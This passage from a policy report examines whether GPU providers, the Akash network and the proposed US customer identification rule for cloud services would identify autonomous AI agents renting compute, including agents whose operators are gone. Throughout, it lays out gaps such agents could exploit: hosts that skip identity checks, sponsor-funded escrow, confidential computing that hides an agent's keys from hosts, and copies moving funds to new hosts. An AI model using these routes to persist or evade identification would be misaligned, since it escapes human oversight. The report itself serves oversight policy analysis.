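| San Francisco Compute (July 2024) | Accurate registration details; documents not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | The company, at once and for any reason |
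| Vast.ai (privacy policy June 2025; the rest undated) | Verified email; no document in the ordinary sign-up instructions | Documents for data centres; instructions conflict for small hosts | Card, cryptocurrency | Spending rate that rises over time | Vast.ai when the balance runs out, other grounds not established; the host, in breach of contract |
| io.net (privacy policy 2024; the rest undated) | May collect name and contact details; documents not established | Hardware, stake and wallet; documents not established | Card, USDC, IO; bank transfer for large customers | Not established | Probably io.net; the host, by switching off |

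The table covers payment and spending more than identity. Only Latitude.sh asks for a government document in its standard sign-up, and customers there can pay $100 instead.

### Why these checks exist

Providers check new customers mainly to avoid losing money. In one common case, a thief rents computers with a stolen card, the real cardholder disputes the charge, and the bank takes the money back from the provider. By then the provider has supplied the computing and, on a marketplace, may owe a host for it. A small hold on the card shows that it works, and a spending limit caps the loss if it is stolen.

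The other common loss comes from people who use free credit to mine cryptocurrency, which turns computing into money with little effort and no need for customers. Vast.ai said in *Vast.ai*, an old thread on the forum of the machine learning teaching group fast.ai, that this was one reason it kept its free credit small. One new user in the thread reported a credit of ten cents.

A simple calculation shows why both small credits and sign-up checks help. Suppose a provider gives each new account free computing worth c dollars, each dollar's worth of computing produces coins worth m dollars, and opening an account costs the miner a dollars in money and effort. The miner's profit per account is

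profit = m × c − a

The revenue from mining with a dollar's worth of rented computing, m, is normally below $1, because otherwise the owners of the machines would mine with them instead of renting them out. A renter who pays full price therefore loses money by mining, but free credit can make it profitable. In a hypothetical example where m is $0.50 and an account costs $1 to open, a $300 credit gives a profit of $149, while a ten-cent credit gives a loss of 95 cents.

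The provider can make a free trial less profitable for miners by giving less credit, or by excluding GPUs as Google does. It can also make accounts harder to open by asking for a phone number, a card or a document. Vast.ai looks for people with several accounts for the same purpose, since a miner's profit grows with the number of accounts.

These measures are not designed to catch an agent that pays its own bills. The provider makes money from an agent that runs a model on a rented GPU at full price. Its operator's card works, its spending is steady, and it has no reason to collect free credit. The provider would have a commercial reason to look more closely only if something changed, such as a failed payment, a complaint or a sudden request for many more machines.

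Fraud prevention can favour customers whose identity is harder to establish. A cardholder can dispute a payment months later, but a cryptocurrency payment is normally final, which makes it safer for a provider worried about losing money. Vast.ai refunds unspent credit to customers who paid by card but not to those who paid in cryptocurrency. A cryptocurrency payment may be less useful than a card payment to an investigator trying to find the operator, although the company that processed it may have its own records.

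These checks matter little to an agent with an identified owner, who can supply the card and answer any questions. An operator who is hiding faces more risk, because a card, phone number or internet address may identify them even if nobody asks for a passport. An agent that has lost its operator is better off with its existing account than with a new one, since at Vast.ai its spending limit would have risen while the operator was still around.

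Fraud checks would be more of an obstacle to the growing population of agents in METR's scenario. If the copies opened many accounts at one company, they would look like a person collecting free credit under several names, which providers already try to detect. They could instead rent more machines through one account, but then they would reach its spending limit or quota and might have to explain to the provider why they needed more.

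## Who could check identity on a permissionless network such as Akash?

Several companies and individuals involved with Akash could check renters' identities, but none of them handles every rental. Only a rule in the marketplace software would cover all renters, and the people who maintain the network would have to agree to it.

Akash, the network that supplies Levangie Labs, has a roadmap in which AI agents replace human engineers as the main buyers of computing. Javed, who describes the roadmap in *Akash*, a review of the network's 2025, sees a sign of this shift in deployments (requests for computing), which rose by 466 percent that year. But leases (actual rentals) rose by only 2.2 percent, so nearly all the extra requests did not lead to rentals. Because the network also suffered a spam attack in March 2025, the figures are weak evidence that agents were renting.

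### How a rental works

Akash uses a reverse auction, in which the buyer states a maximum price and sellers compete to offer less. Akash's *Deployments & Lifecycle* describes these steps:

1. The renter writes a specification that lists the software to run, the processing, memory, storage and GPUs it needs, and the highest acceptable price.
2. The renter sends the specification to the blockchain with a deposit of at least 5 ACT, a prepaid credit worth about a dollar each. A wallet, which holds the renter's cryptographic keys, signs the request. The deposit goes into escrow, an account that holds the money until the host has earned it.
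3. Hosts that can meet the specification submit bids. The order stays open for about five minutes, and bids typically arrive within two.
4. The renter accepts a bid, and the blockchain records a lease between the two parties at that price.
5. The renter sends detailed instructions, called a manifest, straight to the host. The host downloads the software and starts it in a container, a package that keeps it apart from other programs on the machine.
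6. Escrow pays the host about every six seconds, each time the blockchain adds a block of transactions. The rental ends when the renter or the host closes it, or when the money runs out.

There are 600 blocks in an hour, so a deposit of D dollars at a price of p dollars per block lasts

hours = D / (600 × p)

Akash advertises the H100, a data-centre GPU, at $1.33 an hour. At that price, the minimum deposit covers about three and three-quarter hours, and 30 days costs about $958. Software can handle the whole rental, including choosing the lowest bid.

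Someone other than the renter can pay for a rental on Akash. Since October 2025, several parties have been able to pay into one escrow account. Javed gives the example of an organisation that funds a developer's GPU without controlling what runs on it. An agent could therefore keep running on a sponsor's money, and the sponsor might know little about the agent.

The host and the renter don't learn each other's names. The host sees the renter's wallet address and the manifest, and can presumably see the internet addresses that connect to its machine. The renter sees the host's address, price, location and uptime record. Renters can limit an order to hosts an auditor has approved, but according to Akash's *Architectural Overview*, auditors verify the hardware. Anyone can look up the order, the lease and the payments on the blockchain, where the parties appear as addresses.

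### Where someone could add a check

Most newcomers would first use Akash through its Console, a website where they can pay by card. Renters who hold their own keys can use a separate program, Console Air. The other parties involved are the hosts; the businesses that sell Akash's token or resell its GPUs; the developers, led by the company Overclock Labs; and the validators, whose computers agree on what goes into the blockchain.

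| Place for a check | Who a government could order to act | Whom the check would catch | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Console | The company that runs it | Renters who pay there by card | Renting with one's own wallet |
| Console Air | Its publisher | Renters who use the official version | Independent copies and other wallet software |
| Host | Each host separately | Renters who choose that host | Hosts that do not check |
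| Token seller | Exchanges that a company runs | People who buy there | Tokens that arrive as earnings or gifts |
| Reseller | Prime Intellect and similar companies | The reseller's own customers | Renting from the network directly |
| Developers and validators | Overclock Labs and each validator | Every renter, if the network adopted a rule | A copy of the network without the rule, or another network |

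**The Console** works much like an ordinary cloud company. Customers log in with an email address or a Google or GitHub account, and Akash holds the wallet and manages the escrow for them. The company could demand a passport before opening an account, and could stop signing transactions for a customer who failed the check. In September 2025 it tightened its free trial for commercial reasons, and began asking trial customers for a card and closing their deployments after 24 hours. The trial credit was $100 at the time, but a more recent guide lists it as $1.

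An identity check at the Console would affect a lot of business. Akash's *Console Split*, a proposal from April 2026, reports that card customers account for over 85 percent of spending through the Console. This excludes renters who use other software, so card customers' share of all Akash rentals is unknown. An operator with nothing to hide would probably find the Console easiest, since it lets a customer's programs order computing with an access key, as conventional clouds do.

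**Console Air.** Until May 18, 2026, renters could also connect their own wallets to the Console. Beauchamp explained in *Introducing Console Air* that Akash was moving this option to an open-source program renters can run on their own computers. The renter signs every transaction, and the program reaches the same hosts through the same blockchain. *Console Split* promises "no gatekeeping layer between the user and the chain".

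A government could order the company to add an identity check to Console Air or stop publishing it. But the company couldn't change copies people already had, and renters can also reach the blockchain with a command-line tool or other wallet software. Rentals in progress would also continue, as they did when the Console dropped its wallet option.

**Hosts** can decline to bid, and they can close a lease at any time, which returns the unspent deposit to the renter. No other participant has such direct control over a running agent, but hosts have few tools for deciding whom to refuse. *Provider Content Moderation* (Murty, 2024) proposes a shared database of unwelcome applications that each host could adapt to its own policies. The proposal is still a draft, due to be completed at the end of 2026. Akash's *feat*, a proposed change to the host software, would filter renters by wallet address,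 but it is unclear whether the project adopted it.

A list of wallet addresses could help against a renter who had already caused trouble, but it would not identify a new one, because an address carries no name and anyone can create another. A host that wanted a name would have to ask for it outside the auction, and would probably lose business to hosts that did not.

The auction also weakens any check that only some hosts carry out. Suppose that n hosts are willing to serve an order and each of them checks identity with probability c, independently of the others. The chance that at least one doesn't check is

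1 − cⁿ

If 90 percent of hosts check identity and ten hosts bid, the renter has about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one that doesn't check. With 20 bidders, the chance is 88 percent. Nearly all hosts would have to check to keep out a determined renter, although the few that didn't might be expensive or short of suitable GPUs.

Ordering every host to comply has become harder since February 2026, when Akash opened its Homenode service to people with an RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming card at home (Akash, 2026). But authorities could approach Overclock Labs, the company these hosts contract with under the Homenode terms of service. Hosts must give it a name, email address and wallet address, and promise that they are not under US sanctions. The company can close their accounts without notice, so it could presumably make checks on renters a condition of taking part. This leaves open whether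 US law would treat such a host as a provider.

**Token sellers** could check identity, because Console Air users need AKT, Akash's own token, to convert into ACT. Akash's guide names Coinbase and Kraken among the places that sell AKT. Both companies are subject to financial rules and identify their customers. An agent working alone would face the kind of check that every model failed in RepliBench.

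The exchange's records could also help an investigator trace tokens on the public blockchain from a known customer's withdrawal to a lease. But the exchange checks buyers when they open an account, and AKT can change hands many times afterwards. An agent that earns tokens, or receives them from its operator or a donor, never has to deal with the exchange. The exchange also has no particular reason to know that a customer will spend the tokens on computing.

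**Resellers** such as Prime Intellect deal directly with their customers and could check them as any other GPU marketplace could. Horn's *Prime Intellect Integrates Permissionless Akash GPUs* describes how customers rent Akash's GPUs with credits they buy by card, without a wallet. The host may know less than usual about the renter, because the lease could be in the reseller's name. A check would be useful against an operator who wanted the convenience of a card, but it would not affect renters who go to Akash directly.

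**Developers and validators** could require identity checks through the marketplace's rules, which are part of the blockchain software. Akash lists separate modules for deployments, orders and leases, hosts, escrow and audits. Developers could write a rule that refused any order from a blockchain address without proof of an identity check. Auditors already sign statements on the blockchain about hosts' hardware. A company that had seen a renter's passport could sign a similar statement about the renter's blockchain address without publishing the renter's name.

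This would cover people using the Console, Console Air or any other software, because every order has to pass through the same marketplace. But the wallet would keep working if the person who passed the check later abandoned the agent, as a cloud account would.

Akash's developers and validators can act together quickly. During the spam attack of March 2025, they raised the cost of transactions within hours, according to Javed. They had a common interest in stopping spam, but an identity rule would go against the reason many of them joined Akash. Ordering a few validators to leave out a transaction would achieve little, because another of the network's roughly 100 validators could include it.

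Overclock Labs is a more practical target, but it can't impose an identity rule on its own. Token holders vote on major changes and on some of the company's funding, such as Akash's *Core Engineering* proposal to pay for its work in the second quarter of 2026. If token holders accepted the rule, opponents could copy the open-source software and start a network without the rule, but they would have to attract their own hosts and validators.

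Akash may soon stop using its own validators. Daodu (2026), in *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain*, reports that 97.3 percent of the votes cast in a ballot ending November 2 favored moving the AKT token to Solana, a much larger blockchain. Moving the marketplace requires another vote and has no date. After that move, Akash would no longer need its own validators. Solana's validators process transactions for many unrelated projects, so the most likely target for an order would be whoever controlled Akash's marketplace program on Solana.

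### What confidential computing hides from the host

Hosts have traditionally been able to look inside the machines they rent out. Osuri admits in *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash* that renters used to rely on a host's reputation, on audits, and on the assumption that hosts wouldn't bother to inspect containers. In July 2026 Akash introduced an alternative in which the processor encrypts the renter's memory, so that even someone with full control of the host's operating system can't read it.

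Renters request this protection with one extra line in the specification. The host's software then starts the container inside a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. If the renter also asks for a protected GPU, the system encrypts data travelling between the processor and the GPU and turns off performance counters that could leak information. Akash's *Confidential Compute via Kata Containers* explains that data in the GPU's memory stays unencrypted because the design treats the chip package as physically secure.

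Osuri demonstrated the system with a small open-weight model, Llama 3.2 3B. The host could not see the model's weights, the prompt or the answer. An agent running this way could also keep the keys to its wallet in protected memory. The host could then stop the agent but not take its money or sign transactions in its name.

The host still knows how much hardware the renter is using and for how long, how much data is going in and out, and which address is paying. It also receives the manifest, which may reveal what the renter is running. In Osuri's demonstration, the start-up instructions in the manifest included the model's name. But such instructions don't have to describe everything a program does after it starts, and the host can no longer check by looking at the running program.

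This is a problem for the approach in Murty's draft, which relies on recognising unwelcome applications. A host might recognise a known package in the manifest but would struggle to tell an agent from a customer-service chatbot if both ran the same model. Identity checks are less affected because a host can ask for a name before it accepts an order, and shut down the workload afterwards, without reading anything in memory.

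The same technology could in principle support an identity check. A protected machine can produce a signed report on its hardware and the software started on it, which is called remote attestation. Akash built this for renters who want proof that a host's protection is real. A host could ask a renter for similar evidence that the machine had started an approved program, perhaps one that shuts down unless a named person renews it. That would require a new rule and the renter's cooperation, and Akash's design provides for neither.

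Few agents are likely to be using the protection for now. It is optional, and Osuri warned that renters might receive no bids because few hosts offered it. Akash's specification also listed an unresolved problem with protected GPUs on Intel processors. Renters must verify the attestation report themselves, which the demonstration did not do, and a renter who skips this check could trust an unprotected machine.

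The protection slows a small model only modestly. On Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, data enters the protected GPU at no more than about 4 gigabytes a second. The 54-gigabyte version of Qwen3.8 27B would therefore take at least 13.5 seconds to load, and would then run at close to normal speed. A model too large for one Hopper GPU poses a more serious problem, because the direct links between those GPUs are not encrypted. Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs fix both problems.

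### Splitting one model across many machines

On Akash, one host normally runs the renter's whole program. Peer-to-peer designs can split a single model across several people's computers, so nobody needs a machine large enough to hold all of it.

The best-known example is Petals (Borzunov et al., 2022). A language model is a stack of layers, and each participant's computer loads a few consecutive ones. The user's computer turns the text into numbers and sends them to a machine holding the first layers. That machine runs its layers and sends the result to a machine holding the next ones. After the last layer, the result returns to the user's computer, which picks the next token (a word or part of a word). This repeats for each token. If a participant disconnects, the user's software finds another machine with the same layers.

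Every token has to make this whole trip, so network delays limit the speed. If k transfers each take d seconds, then ignoring the calculation itself,

tokens per second ≤ 1 / (k × d)

Five 50-millisecond transfers per token limit the speed to four tokens a second. Borzunov and colleagues managed about one token a second with BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, and the project later reported up to six with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. These results are several years old, but faster GPUs don't reduce the network delay caused by the distance between participants. A few tokens a second is tolerable for a short conversation but slow for an agent writing and testing long programs.

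Another way to divide a model is to split every layer, so that several machines work on the same layer at once. The machines must then exchange results about twice per layer. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers, so each token requires about 160 exchanges, which take eight seconds at 50 milliseconds each. Splitting layers therefore works very badly between strangers' homes, though it works well between GPUs in the same building.

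Many applications avoid the problem by giving each machine a complete copy of a smaller model and dividing the requests among the machines. Akash describes a campaign by Razer, a maker of gaming hardware, that pooled consumer GPUs this way behind a single managed service, which produced images in an average of 3.24 seconds. Such a service is an obvious place for its operator to check users' identities.

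Petals has no equivalent. Volunteers run its public network, so there are no bills or accounts, and a participant sees only numbers arriving from an internet address. Each participant holds a fragment of the model and may serve many users in a minute, who can hardly be called its customers. The nearest thing to a gatekeeper is whoever runs the computers that introduce new participants to the network, but others can set up their own.

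Splitting the model removes the need to rent a GPU, but an agent would still need a computer to run the rest of its software, including the part that sends requests and acts on the answers. An ordinary small server is enough for that, and the company renting it out could still ask who the customer was.

### The case for permissionless access

Supporters of permissionless networks say nobody should need approval to use a computer. In *Akash Accelerate '24*, a report on a 2024 Akash conference, Horn argues that developers should be able to run applications without asking permission or following a cloud company's restrictive policies. Horn says this lets small companies try unusual ideas and gives more people access to powerful AI. At the conference, Osuri and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Erik Voorhees argued that such networks make people less dependent on the goodwill of large companies,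 which could stop releasing open models at any time.

Privacy is another part of the case. Akash's *Billing & Credits* recommends that users pay from a wallet if they want control of their funds and no intermediaries. Supporters also value resilience, because on a network of independent hosts, no single company could take every application offline by failing or changing its mind.

Akash has a commercial interest in these arguments, but people with no stake in it share some of the worry behind them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Cloud Access Restrictions and Content Moderation* (2022) notes that cloud companies can cut people off from information, means of expression and public services, whether at a government's request, under their own terms or for business reasons. A dissident or an unpopular publisher could have good reasons to want a host that doesn't check identity.

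The main objection is that the same arrangement leaves nobody answerable for what a renter does. If an agent on a conventional cloud defrauds someone, the victim can complain to the provider, and the police can ask it for the customer's details. On Akash, the victim may have only a wallet address. The host can truthfully say that it never knew who the renter was and, with confidential computing, that it couldn't see what the agent was doing. Overclock Labs can reply that it was not a party to the lease. If the operator has died or abandoned the agent, there may be no one to find.

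Supporters could answer that a conventional provider's records are often poor, which is true of companies that ask only for an email address and a card. But even poor records give an investigator somewhere to start. The privacy argument gives a reason to protect an operator who is hiding from a repressive government, but it offers little support for an agent that no longer has an operator whose privacy or speech is at stake. However, a host cannot tell these two renters apart from a wallet address.

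A rental on Akash ends when the escrow is empty or the host closes the lease, so the network's advertised "No Off Switch" is true only of the network as a whole. A host that learned its machine was running a harmful agent could stop it within minutes. The remaining deposit would go back to the agent's wallet, and a copy of the agent running elsewhere could use the money to look for another host.

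## Would the proposed US customer identification rule catch an agent?

The proposed rule would catch few unattended agents. Published by the US Commerce Department in January 2024, it would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. An agent using an American's account would avoid this check, and the rule has no category for an agent without an operator. As of December 2026 the rule is still a proposal, so no provider has to follow it.

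### How the proposal came about

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, in response to foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them, and moved to new ones before investigators could learn who they were. The order gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules that would require providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identity of any foreign person who obtained an account (Federal Register, 2021).

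The Commerce Department took three years to propose the rule. It missed its deadline, then asked the public in September 2021 how to write the rule and received 21 comments. A draft reached the White House for review in August 2023, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends EO 13984 Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities NPRM to OMB* (2023).

That October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which gave Commerce two more tasks. It had to require American providers to make sure that foreign resellers of their services also verified customers, and to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce combined both orders in one proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, published the proposal on January 29, 2024,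 and accepted comments until April 29.

### Where it stands in December 2026

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. This ended Commerce's instructions to require reports on AI training and to make foreign resellers verify their customers. The department might still be able to base part of the reseller requirement on Order 13984, which mentions people who sublet computing as well as those who rent it directly. The central requirement, that American providers verify foreign customers, comes from Order 13984 alone.

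Order 13984 appears to be in force. A March 2026 presidential notice (Federal Register, 2026) lists it among the steps taken against foreign cyberattacks and mentions a revocation only for Order 14110. The notice also extended the national emergency on which Order 13984 depends. The emergency now runs until April 1, 2027, according to *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (PRIA, 2026).

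Commerce seems to have taken no public step on the proposal since the comment period closed. The White House reviews significant rules before agencies publish them. On December 4, 2026, its list of pending reviews, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, included no rule about the identity of cloud customers among those received since late July.

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule in November 2026 on remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it as an export control on data centres serving companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, so it is separate from the proposed customer identification rule.

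The Commerce Department could still finish the identification rule, since Executive Order 13984 requires it to write one. In 2024, the department expected to give providers up to a year to comply after it published the final rule.

### What providers would have to do

The Bureau of Industry and Security defined an IaaS product as one that provides processing, storage, networks or similar resources on which customers can run software "that is not predefined". The definition covers whole machines, shares of machines and free trials, so it includes practically all GPU rental. It would presumably not cover access to a model on its developer's servers, because customers there can send requests but can't install their own programs.

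The bureau wanted a wide definition and said the rule would also apply to content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors, and to proxy services, which pass on internet traffic. It considered excluding small providers but decided that attackers could use those too.

Each provider would have to write a Customer Identification Program (CIP), a procedure for identifying customers that suits its size, products and risks. The minimum information is:

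- name and address;
- means and source of payment, such as a card number or the address of a cryptocurrency wallet;
- email address and phone number;
- the internet addresses from which the customer uses or manages the account.

Order 13984 (Federal Register, 2021) had also called for national identification numbers. Commerce left them out because it thought checking them would be unnecessary and too burdensome.

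The bureau was inconsistent about who must supply this information. In its explanation of the rule, it said that providers would collect it from all prospective customers, but the proposed legal text requires the full list only from foreign customers and foreign owners of customers. For everyone else, the provider would choose what to ask in order to establish that the customer is American.

The proposed rule would require providers to verify only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. A "US person" is a citizen, a permanent resident, an organisation formed under US law, or anyone located in the United States. An American living in Paris and a French student living in Boston would both count as US persons.

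To accept a foreign customer, the provider would need a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity. It could rely on documents, other methods, or both, as long as its CIP described them. Cloudflare, for example, might argue that Stripe's confirmation of a customer's identity was sufficient. The provider would normally have to finish the check before opening the account, but its CIP could allow restricted use while the check continued.

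The proposal has several other parts that could affect an agent:

| Part | What it requires | Effect on an unattended agent |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Providers keep identity records for two years after an account closes or someone last uses it | Investigators could look up the customer after the agent had moved on |
| Repeat checks | Providers check periodically that a customer's information is still accurate | A check might reveal that a foreign operator had died or disappeared |
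| Resellers | US resellers have their own CIP or adopt the original provider's; foreign resellers need one too | Renting through a reseller would not avoid the check |
| Special measures | Commerce can ban or restrict accounts linked to a foreign country or person involved in cyberattacks | Providers would have at least 180 days to act, too long to stop a single agent |
| Annual certification | Providers tell Commerce how they verify customers and how many foreign accounts remain unverified | Commerce could see which providers leave such accounts open |

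The revocation of Order 14110 puts the requirement for foreign resellers in doubt.

A provider that runs a program to detect and prevent abuse could also apply for an exemption from the CIP requirements. The program would look for "red flags" such as suspicious identity details, unusual account activity or complaints from victims. Commerce would consult the defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs before granting an exemption, and could withdraw it at any time.

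This alternative focuses more on what customers do than on who they are, so it might be better than a CIP at catching an agent that attacks other computers. But the red flags are signs of cyberattacks, so an agent that pays its bills and attacks nobody might never raise one, even if its operator disappeared long ago.

The maximum civil penalty for a violation would be $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A deliberate violation could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

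### How the rule would treat five accounts

The proposal discusses AI models that customers train, but not AI agents that rent computers. Its effect on an agent would depend on who counts as the customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a customer as an individual or entity that contracts with a provider to create or maintain an account.

If an agent uses its American owner's account, the owner is the customer, and the rule stops applying once the provider has established that the owner is American. The provider wouldn't have to ask whether a person or a program would be using the account, or check later whether the owner was still around.

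Accounts that Americans open and let agents use are probably the most common kind of agent account in the United States, and the Commerce Department deliberately left them out of the proposed rule. Executive Order 13984 concerns foreign attackers, so the department had no reason to examine what Americans do with their own accounts.

The rule would achieve little if providers could take a customer's word that they are American, so the bureau would require "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone who claims to be a US person. It doesn't say how much diligence is reasonable.

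The proposed text is unclear about whether Americans would have to prove their identity. Under one passage, the rule doesn't apply if the provider "determines" that the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. A provider might do that by comparing the billing address, phone number and internet address, which many providers already have. Another passage exempts an account once the provider "verifies" the same thing using the methods it uses for foreigners, which would mean Americans have to prove their identity too.

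Comparing contact details would add little to what Amazon already asks for. If providers had to verify everybody, agents that open their own accounts would face a check closer to the simulated one that every model failed in RepliBench. The bureau asked commenters whether the information it proposed to collect would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones.

The proposed rule would change the most for agents with foreign operators. Vast.ai, whose ordinary sign-up instructions ask only for a verified email address and a payment, would have to collect a foreign renter's name, address and phone number and verify the renter's identity. Latitude.sh could no longer accept $100 of credit in place of establishing a foreign customer's identity.

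An operator willing to be identified would pass the identity check and could then leave the agent unattended, because the provider wouldn't have to ask about supervision. An operator who wanted to stay hidden would need a false or borrowed identity, or a supplier the rule doesn't cover.

A company formed in the United States is a US person even if foreigners own all of it, so the bureau also looks at the company's beneficial owners. These are individuals who own or control at least 25 percent of the company or exercise "substantial control" over it. One foreign beneficial owner is enough to bring the company's account under the rule.

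If five people own equal shares of a company, none of them meets the 25 percent ownership test, and the provider has to ask who exercises "substantial control." The bureau did not define this term and asked the public what it should mean. The term could cover someone who directs a company's agent without owning any of the company, but the provider would first have to find out that this person exists.

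Providers would probably rely heavily on what the company told them. Their CIPs would have to require customers to report new beneficial owners, which works only if customers are honest. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies, data centres and cloud providers, complained that providers could not be sure how many owners a US company had without demanding non-public information from it.

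The online organisations that Hu and Fangting describe, which may slowly collapse and leave an agent behind, would be even harder cases for the rule. Such an organisation could be a customer, because the bureau's definition of an entity includes groups as well as companies, but it might have no member with a 25 percent share and nobody in control.

The bureau defines a person as an individual or an entity, and an individual as a natural person, meaning a human being. An agent is neither an individual nor an entity, so it can't be a customer, a US person or a foreign person. One could argue that a provider renting to an agent with no operator has nobody to verify.

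The provider would more likely be breaking the rule. Its customer identification program (CIP) would have to cover every potential customer and set out when the provider should refuse to open an account because it can't establish who the customer is. A provider that knew no person or organisation was behind a request could hardly form a reasonable belief about the customer's identity. In practice, the agent would have to give somebody's name to sign up, and the provider would then treat it as one of the other four cases.

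Conway Cloud sells servers to agents without any registration. If its creator is a US person, he would need a customer identification program (CIP) and could no longer accept customers known only by a wallet address. He might argue that the rule doesn't cover his customers because they are programs. Commerce could answer that the real customer is the person who funded the agent or whoever controls it.

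An agent that lost its operator after the account opened would be in a better position. If the operator was foreign, a repeat check might go unanswered, and the provider might then restrict or close the account. If the operator was American, the rule would no longer apply to the account.

### Are marketplace hosts and network developers providers?

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a US provider as any US person that offers an IaaS product, including US resellers. Foreign subsidiaries of American companies don't count.

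Vast.ai would almost certainly be a provider, because it is an American company that contracts with the renters and keeps their accounts. It is less clear whether its hosts would be providers too. A person in Ohio who rents out a gaming computer through Vast.ai is a US person and, in the ordinary sense of the word, offers processing on which others can run their own software. The proposal has no minimum size that would exempt such a host.

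The better argument for leaving the host out of the rule is that the renter has an account with Vast.ai, not the host. The rule defines an account as a formal business relationship for providing IaaS products, and a customer as someone who contracts for an account. On this view, the host only supplies Vast.ai with a machine.

Commerce could also treat the host as the original provider and Vast.ai as its reseller, in which case both would need a CIP. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition pointed out that the reseller usually has the customer's contact and payment details, while the company that owns the hardware may have no reason to see them. The proposal lets a reseller adopt the original provider's CIP but doesn't provide for the reverse. A home host might therefore have to identify renters whose names Vast.ai never reveals.

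The rule may not cover machines abroad. It applies to products owned by a US person or operated in the United States. A Czech host's computer rented out through Vast.ai meets neither condition, but the rental service belongs to an American company, so coverage depends on whether the "product" is the machine or the service.

A host on Akash is more exposed to the rule, because it leases its machine directly to a renter who may have no account with any company. The lease, recorded on the blockchain, looks much like the formal business relationship in the rule's definition of an account. If it counts as one, an American host would need to have a written customer identification program (CIP), verify the identities of foreign renters, and submit a certification every year.

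Few home hosts could manage this. A GPU rented out at $0.43 an hour would take about 66 years to earn enough to pay a single $250,000 fine. Many American hosts would presumably leave the network or rely on a company to check renters for them. Renters could then turn to hosts abroad, unless the US hosts had the best machines.

The company that runs Akash's Console would probably count as a provider if it is a US person, because it manages accounts for its customers. The bureau treats US resellers as providers, so a US company such as Prime Intellect that resells computing would itself be one.

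Developers who only write the marketplace software have no accounts or customers; they publish a program that other people use to offer computing. Nothing in the proposal clearly makes them providers. But the enforcement section prohibits aiding or supporting an act that breaks a direction or determination from Commerce. If Commerce banned a particular foreign person from renting American computing, it could try to use this provision against developers who knowingly helped that person. The provision would be much harder to apply to someone who had published general-purpose code.

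Commerce would need to settle these questions before it could enforce the rule on marketplaces. The proposal covers resellers at length but does not specifically address networks on which thousands of people can each offer a machine.

### Would it stop anyone who wanted to hide?

In a comment on the 2024 proposal, Vincent Voci, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked the government to revise or withdraw Order 13984 itself. Voci (2024) argued that a CIP depends on malicious customers telling the truth about who and where they are. Skilled attackers hide their location, use other people's credentials and appear to be Americans.

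This objection is strongest when an operator is hiding, because that person can deceive the provider. It is weaker for an agent working alone, which would have to obtain and use a false identity without help. The objection also assumes that the rule's only purpose is to keep attackers out. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave another purpose, which was to help police obtain records. A false name is poor evidence, but the payment details and IP addresses collected with it may still be useful.

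Both trade groups cited a September 2023 report from the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, whose members come largely from industry. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, the committee concluded that the identity checks described in Order 13984 were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign attackers and could cause friction with allies. The committee recommended first developing best practices against abuse.

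The committee's conclusion isn't decisive. The committee was considering checks that included national identification numbers, which Commerce dropped four months later. Industry members also had an interest in avoiding the cost. Still, Commerce produced no measurement showing that identity checks reduce attacks from rented servers, and admitted it lacked the data to value the benefits.

The two sides also disagreed about the comparison with banks. The department noted in *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) that other industries already have similar know-your-customer requirements. Voci replied that banks can rely on international agreements and shared standards, while foreign cloud companies generally don't verify identities, so strict American rules could send customers abroad. Voci suggested limiting the rule to customers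 from countries of concern, or at least exempting those from allied countries.

That exemption would save money but would make the rule less useful against agents, because an operator in an allied country can abandon an agent as easily as an operator anywhere else.

### Would Americans have to prove their identity too?

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that the threat of large fines under the proposed rule would push providers to demand documents from everyone, since a provider can't know that a customer isn't foreign without finding out who the customer is. The coalition warned that people would in effect need "a license to use the Internet".

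The coalition also thought the definition of IaaS was loose enough to cover blogs and online storage. It said the Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios and supported a broad rule, had argued that web hosting and domain registration should count. Commerce had already rejected part of that argument by excluding domain registration. A definition limited to substantial computing power would answer much of the coalition's objection and still cover GPU rental.

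The coalition's concern about Americans is harder to answer, and Commerce avoided the choice it raises between light and thorough checks. Foreign operators have an obvious reason to claim to be American if providers check Americans lightly. Checking everyone thoroughly would make the rule much better at catching agents, but every ordinary American customer would have to give up some privacy because of a rule about foreign hackers.

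The second option may also face a legal obstacle. The coalition doubted that the emergency powers law behind the order lets Commerce regulate dealings entirely between Americans. If the coalition is right, Commerce couldn't extend verification to every American's account by rewriting the proposal, and Congress might have to pass a new law.

Voci warned that collecting information on European customers could conflict with European data protection law and increase distrust of American cloud companies. Commerce had said in the proposal that it tried to make the requirements consistent with such laws, so that either the laws wouldn't protect the information or an exception would apply.

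Commerce's other replies address the 2021 comments, because it would normally respond to the 2024 comments in a final rule. It let providers design their own CIPs because earlier commenters had asked for flexibility. It excluded foreign subsidiaries and offered the exemption for abuse prevention for similar reasons. Voci welcomed the exemption but wanted clear deadlines for decisions, a right of appeal, and at least two years to set up a CIP after an application.

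The coalition found the exemption too vague to rely on and worried that it could cost more than the CIP it replaced. BSA (2024), a software trade association, also submitted comments on April 25, 2024.

### What would it cost?

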